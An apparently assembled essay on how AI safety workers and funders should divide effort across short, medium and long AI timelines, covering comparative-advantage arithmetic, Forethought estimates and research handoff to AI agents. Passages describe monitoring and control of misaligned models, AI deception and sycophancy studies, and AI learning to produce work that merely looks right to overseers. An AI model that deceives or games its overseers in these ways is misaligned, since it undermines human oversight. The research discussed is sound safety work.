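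One of these measures is to have copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. This should make mistakes easier to catch and give the company a better training signal. If training still produces a model with the wrong goals, access controls and monitoring should limit the harm. A cheap monitor checks what the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable, more expensive one.

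Shah and colleagues' paper excludes research that could take many years to produce results, so it does not split effort evenly between early and late AI arrival. They think some slower research is worth funding, including agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves). But they think a leading AI developer's main safety program should focus on work it can use at any time.

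Developers have a reason to prepare for early arrival that most other actors lack, because only they can build safeguards into their own models. Someone else could invent a safeguard for Google DeepMind's models, for example, but that would be a poor substitute if the company had nothing ready when it needed it. The usual argument for specializing, that others will cover the dates one leaves out, doesn't apply to work nobody else can do.

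The approach is a good hedge across arrival dates, but mainly for AI built with broadly the current methods. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in inputs such as computing power, so the company can prepare for the next few increases in scale, test its safeguards as models improve, and leave more powerful systems until later. They also assume that developers will keep using broadly the current methods. If transformative AI arrives in 2045 and works on quite different principles, safeguards designed for the models of 2025 may be of little use, and the slower bets could matter more.

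### The two stages of Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a short-term and a longer-term program for developing "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no aims of its own. In the short term, they would give an existing model further training (fine-tuning) so that it can serve as a guardrail, estimating how much harm an AI's proposed action might do so that dangerous actions can be blocked. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch. Existing models learn by imitating people and by earning rewards, and Bengio and colleagues think both can produce goals that nobody intended. They expect a new system trained only to estimate probabilities to offer much stronger guarantees.

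They call this "anytime preparedness" and, unlike Shah and colleagues, explicitly describe it as hedging their bets. They would fund work on the guardrail and the new system in parallel, so that the best available safeguard keeps improving. They accept that there might only be time for the weaker short-term measures.

Parallel work is easier to justify here than in the example of the tool and the system, because the stages seem to need different people. Fine-tuning a guardrail is largely engineering, while the new system still needs a good deal of theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) supplied some of that theory. Six of its sixteen authors list no affiliation with LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, so the work drew partly on people outside LawZero's staff. The two stages also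 overlap in purpose, since the new system could itself serve as a guardrail.

LawZero was still pursuing both stages in 2026. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, told him that a totally new model would come "maybe at the end". The same month, LawZero said it expected Scientist AI to be both a guardrail for other companies' systems and a research tool. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to develop "a fundamentally new form" of AI, and still included guardrails for today's models among the expected uses. The announcement emphasized the long-term stage more than Saine had in July.

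The long-term stage remains far from a finished system. In the June paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But they give only requirements, not a complete algorithm, for one essential step, which turns raw text into records that separate what someone claimed from what is true. Their argument also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* (roughly, "The most cited researcher in the world"), Bengio is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. He founded the project, and his judgment will be hard to test until the missing step exists.

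The guardrail may also come too late for the shortest timelines. It was still a goal 17 months after Bengio and colleagues published the plan. If AI overtakes top human experts before 2028, LawZero will have to finish the guardrail and persuade companies to use it before then.

LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year, which should make it much easier to run two programs. Patriquin doesn't say how the staff divide their time between the two stages. If all the staff at an organization of the same size could work on either stage, and its programs had little in common, it would probably do better to finish the guardrail first.

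## Which actors should take which timelines?

A safety engineer at a leading AI company should usually prepare for AI arriving early, and a high-school student should usually prepare for it arriving late, even if they agree on the odds. The engineer, unlike the student, can change the models her company will release next year. The choice is harder for people in between, because it depends on who else could do the same work. Economists analyze such choices using comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a role if she would give up less other useful work to take it than others would.

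### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains comparative advantage with two invented people. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 and 4. If outreach has room for both, they should both do it, for a total impact of 11, and neither needs to consider what the other does.

Now suppose a second person in either role would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 8. If they swap, it is 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is a better researcher, because moving from outreach to research loses 3 units for him and would lose 5 for her.

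This reasoning matters only if each additional person in a role adds less than the last, or if the roles depend on each other, as an event needs both an organizer and someone to publicize it. Otherwise everyone can do what they do best.

People must also respond to one another's choices. If Dave will take the outreach place whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing there and 2 units in research, so research becomes her best option. In international trade, prices lead countries to respond in this way, because a country that is relatively good at making cloth earns more by selling cloth and buying wine. AI safety has no such prices, so people have to find out what others are doing, roughly agree on what the field needs, and be willing to change what they work on.

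The last condition is a mismatch between people's skills and the work. If half the work is research but 70% of people are best at research, some of the extra 20% should do something else. AI safety probably has a similar mismatch across timelines. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that many people in the field are still quite junior. That suggests the field has plenty of people who could do their best work on long timelines and fewer who can do much about a 2027 timeline.

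### Three people and three dates

The same method works for timelines. Suppose a lab engineer, a policy fellow and a student agree that short timelines have a 25% chance, medium ones 50% and long ones 25%. Each timeline has room for one person. The table uses invented figures to show the expected impact each person would have working on each timeline. The figures in brackets show their impact if AI arrives on that timeline.

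| Person | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer | 10 (40) | 7 (14) | 3 (12) |
| Policy fellow | 6 (24) | 5 (10) | 2 (8) |
| Student | 2 (8) | 3 (6) | 2 (8) |

The engineer has an absolute advantage, since she scores at least as high as the others on every timeline, but she can cover only one. The total is highest, at 17, when the engineer prepares for short timelines, the fellow for medium and the student for long. If each person instead chose the timeline where they score highest, the engineer and the fellow would both prepare for short timelines, the student would prepare for medium ones, nobody would prepare for long ones, and the total would be 13.

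The engineer should take short timelines, the fellow medium, and the student long. The fellow loses only 1 point by moving from short to medium, while the engineer would lose 3. Similarly, the student loses 1 point by moving from medium to long, while the fellow would lose 3.

Even a large change in the forecast may not change who should do what, though it can change how much the whole group expects to achieve. If the three agreed on a 10% chance of short timelines, 35% of medium and 55% of long, which is close to Toby Ord's view, the same arrangement would still be best. It would also be best at 60%, 30% and 10%. But at 5%, 45% and 50%, the engineer and the fellow should swap.

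Delaney argues more generally, without the arithmetic, that people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines and high-schoolers more on long ones, even if both groups assign the same probability to each date. The division of labor doesn't require disagreement about dates, though disagreement can be a further reason to specialize.

### More than one place for each date

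Many people in AI safety can work on each range of timelines, and a second person usually still adds value. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how much comparative advantage matters in large groups, where adding one person hardly lowers the value of the next. Comparative advantage can still matter a lot if people are much better suited to some timelines than to others.

In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 workers, one more ordinary worker was worth 0.0005 on short timelines, 0.00133 on medium and 0.003 on long. Suppose an engineer does as much as eight ordinary workers on short timelines, two on medium and one on long. She would add 0.004 on short, 0.0027 on medium and 0.003 on long, so she should work on short timelines even though they are the most crowded. In that field, anyone more than six times as productive on short timelines as on long ones should choose short over long. A few people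 with access to the leading companies may well have that large an advantage, but most newcomers won't.

The rule for a large field compares ratios and the rule for single places compares differences, so they sometimes disagree. Dave is 50% as good as Carlie at research and 57% as good at outreach, so in a large community of Carlies and Daves, the Daves might belong in outreach. Dave also belongs in outreach if the two roles need each other so much that the total is research multiplied by outreach. The total is then 2 × 4 = 8 with Dave in outreach and 7 × 1 = 7 with him in research. An 80,000 Hours appendix uses this formula and still puts Dave in research, but only because it lowers his outreach score from 4 to 3.

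Scores for different date ranges should usually be added, because AI arrives in only one of the three ranges and success in that range doesn't depend on work aimed at the other two. Roles within a range can still depend on each other. A new safeguard for 2027, for example, may need both an engineer to build it and an official to require it. The engineer, the fellow and the student are assigned to the same ranges under either rule.

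### What suits someone to a date

The clearest advantage on short timelines is already having an influential job. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, while US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Someone who already has such a job can start at once, but her advantage may not last. Other companies may have overtaken her employer by 2035, which is why the engineer's figures in brackets fall so steeply after the short range.

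The timelines a person is best placed to work on depend partly on their age and seniority. A student who is 18 at the end of 2027 will be 26 at the end of 2035 and 36 at the end of 2045, and could be running a department if AI arrives in 2045. An official who is 57 at the end of 2027 will be 65 and then 75, and will probably have retired by 2045. Age matters even more in careers that advance slowly. Forethought points out that supporting candidates for state or junior national offices is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates can use those offices to reach more powerful ones.

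Citizenship affects which governments a person can work for, and getting a new one usually takes years. An American can apply for posts in Washington that are closed to most foreigners. Delaney expects policy work in China and in middle powers (countries with some influence that don't lead in AI) to matter more on medium and long timelines. Forethought thinks a strong AI safety community in China would take a long time to build and would matter most if AI came late. A Chinese researcher may therefore have an advantage on long timelines that most of today's field lacks, even if an American colleague is the better scientist.

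A person's contacts also affect which timelines suit them. Someone who knows many people at AI companies can get an idea adopted quickly, while someone who knows many talented undergraduates can do more for a field that will need them in ten years.

People can easily confuse their group's influence with their own. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), asked other forum users how to weigh such factors because his own timelines were getting shorter. He noted that the longer AI took, the more likely it was that someone in Asia would build it, and he had much more influence in the West. One commenter told him to ask about himself rather than "we". The commenter argued that American researchers as a whole might lose influence over the next twenty years while Kokotajlo's grew, and that his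 share of the total was too small for the total to predict much about him. The same caution applies to any estimate of the leverage of "the AI safety community".

Unlike labor, money can be saved. A foundation that spends nothing in 2027 still has the money in 2035, plus any return, but a researcher who does nothing in 2027 can't use that year later. Money is only useful if there are people to pay, though, so it also matters who earns it and who does direct work. 80,000 Hours imagines 30 Carlies who could each produce 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and 30 Daves who could each produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60 units. So the Daves should be the donors, even though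 each Carlie could donate twice as much.

People rarely know one another's scores. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job that looks best on its own, then adjusting for any good evidence about other people. Candidates can ask a hiring manager how much better they would be than the next applicant, and what that applicant would do if not hired. The fellow has a good reason to decline the short-timeline post if he learns that an experienced engineer would take it instead. Two people who have never met will find it harder to coordinate this way. Many people also compare themselves with their friends, who tend to have similar skills, so an engineer surrounded by other engineers may not notice how rare her skills are in the field as a whole.

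### Forethought's estimates

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to put numbers on leverage, leaving aside how likely each date is. They divided safety work into two kinds. Some of it reduces the risk of an AI takeover, and they value that work as

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Other work makes the future better if AI doesn't take over, for instance by preventing people from using AI to stage coups. Its value is

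improvement in that future × probability of avoiding takeover.

The value of working on a timeline is how much a person can change multiplied by how much that change is worth, but arguments about leverage usually leave out the second factor. For example, averting an AI takeover in 2027 achieves less if a small group then seizes power anyway.

The two authors estimated the value of a future without takeover by assuming that nearly all of it comes from the chance of a near-best outcome. Each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Every row in the table is conditional on success in the rows above it.

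| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war and engineered disease | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
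| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration here means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor reached her 2027 figure by giving China a 10% chance, and the United States an 85% chance, of gaining a lead that no rival could challenge. She put the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China gained that lead and 22% if the United States did. The total risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. By 2045 she thought a Chinese lead more likely than an American one (50% against 35%), which offsets the lower risk of an American coup.

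On these figures, Taylor's estimates make a future without takeover worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's make it worth 54% more. The note rounds this to 30–50%, and puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 55–90%. The top of that second range seems to contain an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower her figure from 93% to about 75%.

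A person choosing between 2027 and 2035 can use the first comparison as a threshold. If she could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on a 2035 timeline, then by MacAskill's figures, 2027 is the better choice only if she could cut risk by more than about 1.5 points on a 2027 timeline. According to the note, well-informed researchers and policymakers who can act immediately would plausibly meet this condition. On short timelines, the field is likely to run out of skilled people before money, so their time is especially valuable.

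Funders face the opposite problem, because they would struggle to start organizations and train staff by the end of 2027. A later date gives them longer to build up, and perhaps time to hire large numbers of human-level AI workers while people can still control them. The effective altruism community has historically grown by about 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. The note therefore places direct workers at the near end of its two-to-ten-year range and funders at the far end.

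MacAskill and Taylor suggest that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, focus on timelines of ten years or more. They expect the chance of avoiding takeover to be higher on longer timelines, but aren't sure whether such people could achieve more or less by then. This recommendation has weaker support than the other two. If the chance of avoiding takeover is, say, 80% on short timelines, it can rise to at most 100% on longer ones, which would make this work at most a quarter more valuable. A researcher who expected to lose a quarter of her influence by 2045 would therefore do no better by focusing on that date. MacAskill and Taylor also expect the field's influence over AI projects to fall as governments take control or development moves to China.

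The authors acknowledge that their figures are very uncertain. They initially thought the future would be better on longer timelines, but changed their minds during the exercise. They say they could easily have ranked short timelines first with a slightly different model, or with the same model on another day. Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection.

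Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from these weakest inputs. The row for extreme concentration of power makes 2035 only 5% better on Taylor's figures and 8% better on MacAskill's, while the rows for good values and reflection together make it 25% and 47% better. Less extreme concentration of power does affect the row for good values. Some of the note's background assumptions are also open to dispute. One is that progress after automation will be slower if AI arrives late. Kokotajlo expected the opposite in 2020, because more computing hardware would be waiting for any new breakthrough.

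The thresholds are rough, but the method is useful to anyone comparing dates. The difference between funders and direct workers comes mainly from how fast each can use its resources, which doesn't depend on the table.

### A degree or a job

A graduate deciding whether to study or start work faces this choice. In *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), an essay on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin considers a master's in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028. He assumes that the degree makes the graduate 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that.

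For someone who plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, starting work now and studying first are equally valuable. Starting now gives seven years of work, and studying first gives five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven years of work.

Levin thinks it is more useful to forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of them will come before or after any particular technical milestone. He takes his figures from Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed them in conversation, and multiplies each by his own guess at leverage.

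| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the adjustment, the graduate gives up 15 points by studying and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is the better choice. With the adjustment, the graduate gives up 44 points by studying and gains only 17. Levin concludes that the graduate should take the job, though he doesn't say that nobody should study.

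He also says the leverage figures may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. But his conclusion doesn't need a multiplier as high as 3, because the job is better whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following eight years. If the multiplier of 3 measures only how much risk a person can remove, adjusting for Forethought's estimates of the future's value would lower it to about 2, which is still well above 1.2.

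For a young person, the assumption that she would be as useful in 2027 as later matters more. Many graduates spend their first two years learning the job. If, without the degree, she would be less than 40% as effective in those two years as she would be later, studying is the better choice even with a multiplier of 3. An experienced official considering the same degree should almost certainly stay at work.

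### Should most people focus on short timelines?

In his reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt accepted that forecasts should be wide and that people should plan accordingly, but he drew a different practical conclusion. He thinks work aimed at short timelines has higher leverage, partly because if AI arrives early, the risk is greater and the world will be more like today's. He added that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that people may think better about a concrete, immediate problem than a distant one.

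He also sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and other experts' views would shift his estimate only slightly later. Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if AI arrives later. One reader doubted this, arguing that AI companies use the prospect of AI arriving soon to justify advancing it.

Whether greater risk means greater leverage depends on how great the risk is. In one common model, a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. A small effort then raises the probability of success, p, roughly in proportion to p × (1 − p), so it helps most when success and failure are equally likely. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% on short timelines and 10% on long ones, the same effort does nearly three times as much good on short timelines (0.25/0.09). If the risks are 95% and 50%, it does about five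 times as much good on long ones. Greenblatt says his argument is sensitive to his views on risk. Delaney notes that someone very pessimistic might invest in long timelines, because those are the worlds where success is still possible.

Even if short timelines have more leverage, that doesn't settle who should work on them. If every short-timeline score in the example of the engineer, the fellow and the student were tripled, the best arrangement with one place for each date would stay the same, because the engineer's advantage on short timelines would grow along with everyone else's scores. Greenblatt's case for moving more people therefore works only if short timelines have room for them.

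Suppose they do, and a second person there keeps some fraction of his full value. With the original scores, the fellow should join the engineer if that fraction is more than two-thirds, leaving the student to work on medium timelines. If leverage on short timelines is three times higher, 22% is enough. The student should join them only if a third person keeps more than half her value. So the advice can be right for two of the three people, and it is most likely to be wrong for the one who can contribute least right away.

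Greenblatt allows for this in a footnote, where he says he means most people "or at least most of the quality-weighted labor supply", which is a much weaker claim. If we measure quality by the original short-timeline scores, the engineer supplies 10 of the 18 available units. So in the arrangement that totals 17, most of the quality-weighted labor is on short timelines, even though two of the three people work on other timelines.

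His short timelines may also include some of what counts as medium here. Half his probability falls within five years, and his arguments about a familiar world apply to much of that period. His advice is therefore close to Forethought's, which is that direct workers aim at the near end of two to ten years. Delaney also leans slightly towards shorter timelines, and suggests that the field as a whole act on roughly the 30th percentile of its forecast. The 30th percentile falls within about five years on Greenblatt's forecast and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's.

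Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a counterargument about work on improving the future, as opposed to preventing a takeover. If a large share of the field should do such work, and that work has more leverage when AI arrives late, then many people should focus on long timelines. He currently accepts neither premise, but says he is very uncertain. The assignment argument can justify having some people focus on long timelines even if leverage is higher on short ones, so he has less to disagree with there. For example, a political philosopher with no route into an AI company or a ministry might add very little to preparations for 2027 but a good deal to work on how people should share power in 2045.

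## Can long-timeline work be left to people, or AI systems, in the future?

Some long-timeline work can be left to people in the future. If AI arrives in 2045, people will have had all of the 2030s to prepare for it, but only people working now can do much about an arrival in 2028. This suggests working on short timelines now and on long timelines later, if AI has not arrived by then. This approach suits concrete technical problems much better than things that take many years to build, such as a research field.

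### Short timelines first

Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2015 report for prioritizing scenarios where AI arrives early. Only people already at work can reduce risks that come early, while many others will have a chance to reduce those that come later. Today's workers therefore make up a larger share of all the labor that will go into preparing for early arrival, and with diminishing returns, each of them makes more difference to those scenarios.

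A toy example from a forum post shows how far this reasoning can go. A planner directs 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal odds, and the planner wants to put the same total work into preparing for each date. If AI hasn't arrived after ten years, all 500 people will spend the second decade preparing for the later date, so the planner only has to decide what they do in the first.

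| Share of the first decade's work aimed at the 10-year date | Person-years for the 10-year date | Person-years for the 20-year date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 6,250 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Everyone has to work on the 10-year date first. Initially splitting people evenly between the two dates to match the odds would give the later date three times as much work.

Equal totals are a reasonable target here because they do the most good whenever the two dates have equal odds and equal leverage and returns diminish in the same way for both. With uneven odds and logarithmic returns, a 20% chance of arrival in ten years would justify devoting 2,000 of the 10,000 person-years to that date, which is 40% of the first decade's work. If the early date were only three years away, a 15% chance of it would be enough to justify assigning everyone to it until then, because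 the first three years supply only 15% of the twenty-year total.

The argument is stronger if the field is growing. If the planner's workforce grew by 15% a year, only about a fifth of the twenty years' work would be done in the first decade. Even if everyone spent that decade on the early date, the late date would still get about four times as much work.

The planner also assumes that people can switch immediately from one date to the other and, more importantly, that a year of work on the late date is as useful in the second decade as in the first.

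### Work that can't wait

In an essay that predates Cotton-Barratt's report, Toby Ord explained why that last assumption can fail in either direction. Because people foresee the distant future poorly, someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done late. But work that corrects the field's direction, trains its members or recruits new ones has longer to produce benefits if it starts early, and he thought an early start could plausibly make such work ten times as valuable.

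In the planner's example, the number of people who should prepare for the late date during the first decade depends heavily on the kind of work. Let k be the value of a first-decade year spent on the late date, divided by the value of a second-decade year. With equal odds and logarithmic returns, the share of first-decade workers who should prepare for the late date is ½ × (1 − 1/k), or zero if k is 1 or less. If k is 2, 125 of the 500 people should start on the late date at once. That number rises to 225 if k is 10, as Ord suggests for recruiting and training, and falls to zero if k is a tenth, as he suggests for specific research.

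In *Broad Timelines*, Ord illustrates compounding with Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. If it had grown at a constant rate from its two founders, starting five years later would have left it with only about 800 members now. Real growth is never that smooth, and money can sometimes speed it up. Successful organizations are also a biased sample, since the many that never grew are rarely written about. Ord warns in an older essay that growth slows once a movement has reached the people most naturally interested in it, and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

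Some work is slow because each step depends on the one before. A new department that admits its first doctoral students in 2027 might graduate them in 2032, and those graduates' own students around 2038. Ten times the budget in 2037 could pay for ten departments, but not for professors who already had a decade of experience in the subject. Ord compares this kind of work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one story before starting the next. He was less certain about this reason than about the others, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If AI arrives in 2045, delays that short are a much better reason to start research in 2040 than in 2027.

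In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described the division of labor between present and future people as comparative advantage over time. He argued that people today should often leave concrete problems to people in the future, who will see more clearly which ones need solving. People today are better placed to build communities, institutions and ways of making decisions, because the benefits compound. He was thinking mainly of AI more than 25 years away. For AI arriving in 10 to 25 years, he emphasized careers, networks and academic fields, which people would have to start building soon.

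The second calculation in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report models this effect. He supposed that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to all past work on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. An extra year of work then matters most where people have done the least. His colleagues' median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much past work as early arrival. Multiplying this by 0.22, their estimate of the relative odds of early arrival, gives 0.66 as the relative value of extra work on early arrival. Extra work on late arrival is therefore about one and a half times as valuable. He chose the assumptions to favor late arrival, to balance his first model, and expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that people working on late arrival should concentrate on attracting attention and more work.

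These arguments date from when forecasts were longer. When Ord wrote his older essay, a survey of experts gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, some 25 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away. The shorter timeline favors doing more direct work now, because growth has less time to compound and it is easier to see which specific research will be useful.

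Slow projects can still be worth starting. On Ord's figures, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value, so it only has to be 1.25 times as good as a project with immediate results. If direct work is worth twice as much now as later because so few people are doing it, the threshold rises to 2.5. Delaying the book makes it riskier, because an author who starts in five years needs AI to take at least ten years to arrive, and Ord's forecast puts the chance of an earlier arrival between 20% and 50%. Ord hesitated over his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he thought AI might be too close, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done.

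### Does short-timeline work keep its value?

Working on short timelines first is safer if the results remain useful when AI comes late. Greenblatt thinks they usually do, and that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well either kind of work transfers, so this is an experienced researcher's impression.

The skills people gain from working on near-term AI safety will probably still be useful if timelines are long, but some of what they build probably won't be. An engineer who spends three years on safeguards for current models will still know how to run a safety team in 2040, though the safeguards may be useless by then. Ord points out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. He advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches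 tailored to today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders.

In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 workers, a newcomer did equally well working on short or long timelines if 30% of short-timeline work carried over. Work that loses 5% of its value each year keeps about 60% after ten years, well above that threshold, while work that loses 15% a year keeps only about 20%. A researcher who uses carry-over to justify working on short timelines should therefore be able to say which parts of the work will last.

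Long-timeline work is more useful if timelines turn out to be short when it produces results early. A campaign for local office will probably have achieved very little for AI safety by 2028, while a new doctoral program may have students doing useful research within two years. Abstract theory looks like the worst case, since an unfinished theory usually doesn't help engineers, but it could become useful sooner if AI systems can finish it.

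### Handing unfinished research to AI

In the forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that researchers can reasonably work on problems they have no hope of solving for decades. Once AI systems can do research, people will have to tell them what to work on. A half-developed theory gives people a way to direct the AI, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. The argument applies mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and methods for controlling AI are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

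The opposite view is that AI will do most of the safety work in a final "crunch time", so present work matters little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, another forum essay, suggests that this view may reflect a lack of ideas, but says it has some logic. If human and AI research add up, and AI does a thousand times as much, today's contribution hardly matters. But if good human ideas multiply what AI achieves, doubling their quality could double the final result.

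In a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Ord's forecast for books is a 20% chance that AI arrives before the work is done. On that forecast, the work's expected value is 80% of its full value if unfinished research is worthless, and 82% if it keeps a tenth of its value. For someone 95% sure that AI will come first, the figure rises from 5% to 14.5%. The possibility of a handoff therefore matters most to people who are nearly certain that time is short, and even they may do better to work on existing models or governance, the alternatives Charbel-Raphaël proposed. Charbel-Raphaël also suggested that flawed theories could mislead the AI, and that theorists may find the argument attractive because it justifies what they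 already do.

Nikola Jurkovic argued that someone has to decide that the AI systems will pursue a given line of research. If neither the leaders of AI companies nor the AI systems they defer to rate it highly, the early work will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should do more to make their ideas credible, prepare to supervise AI agents, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort.

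John Wentworth replied that company leaders would matter little, because outsiders could use the same models as long as one leading company sold access. Others doubted that this would last. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling models that were too useful for cyberattacks. Gan (2026) now provides some evidence for Teixeira's view in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reporting that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But this matters only for research that needs a lot of computing power, and some alignment research needs surprisingly little.

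### What automated researchers could do in 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The researchers did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

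For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip, and sharing their results. They were scored on how much of the gap between the original model's behavior and perfect behavior their methods closed, averaged over several benchmarks. For every failure, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

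The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The setup favored the agents because they tested about 150 methods and kept the best, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

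In a part of the study more relevant to handing over unfinished ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the humans' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no clear difference, but the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so this may not mean that drafting agendas for AI to finish is unhelpful. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because they ran each version once.

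The agents also stayed close to published work. In the runs on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper. This gives some support to Vladimir_Nesov's claim that human research determines which directions AI takes up, though the influence came through the shared literature and not through one researcher's suggestion. It also supports Charbel-Raphaël's worry, since agents that follow the literature this closely may repeat its mistakes. Chen and colleagues partly remedied this by having another model reject unoriginal proposals, which made the agents' methods more novel without lowering their benchmark scores. But in a separate test using simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

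All this concerns problems that people already knew how to measure. The paper's arXiv version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Anthropic also reported in 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, another problem that already had a standard metric. Agent foundations has no comparable score to improve, so these results provide little evidence about whether AI could finish its theories.

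Chen and colleagues propose that humans build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid each human researcher $150, which supports Jurkovic's advice to postpone heavy engineering. A theorist who turns a vague worry into something measurable may therefore leave more for AI to use than one who proposes another solution.

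### Research that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why other work is riskier to hand over. They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding which directions a field should pursue. If people train AI on their own approval, it will learn to produce research that looks right to them, and its remaining mistakes will be the ones they are least likely to notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

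Human researchers make serious mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. They had time to correct their mistake, but in AI safety, people might deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the error. Human research is therefore valuable beyond its direct results, because it trains people who can judge the AI's work and provides evidence that doesn't come from the same models.

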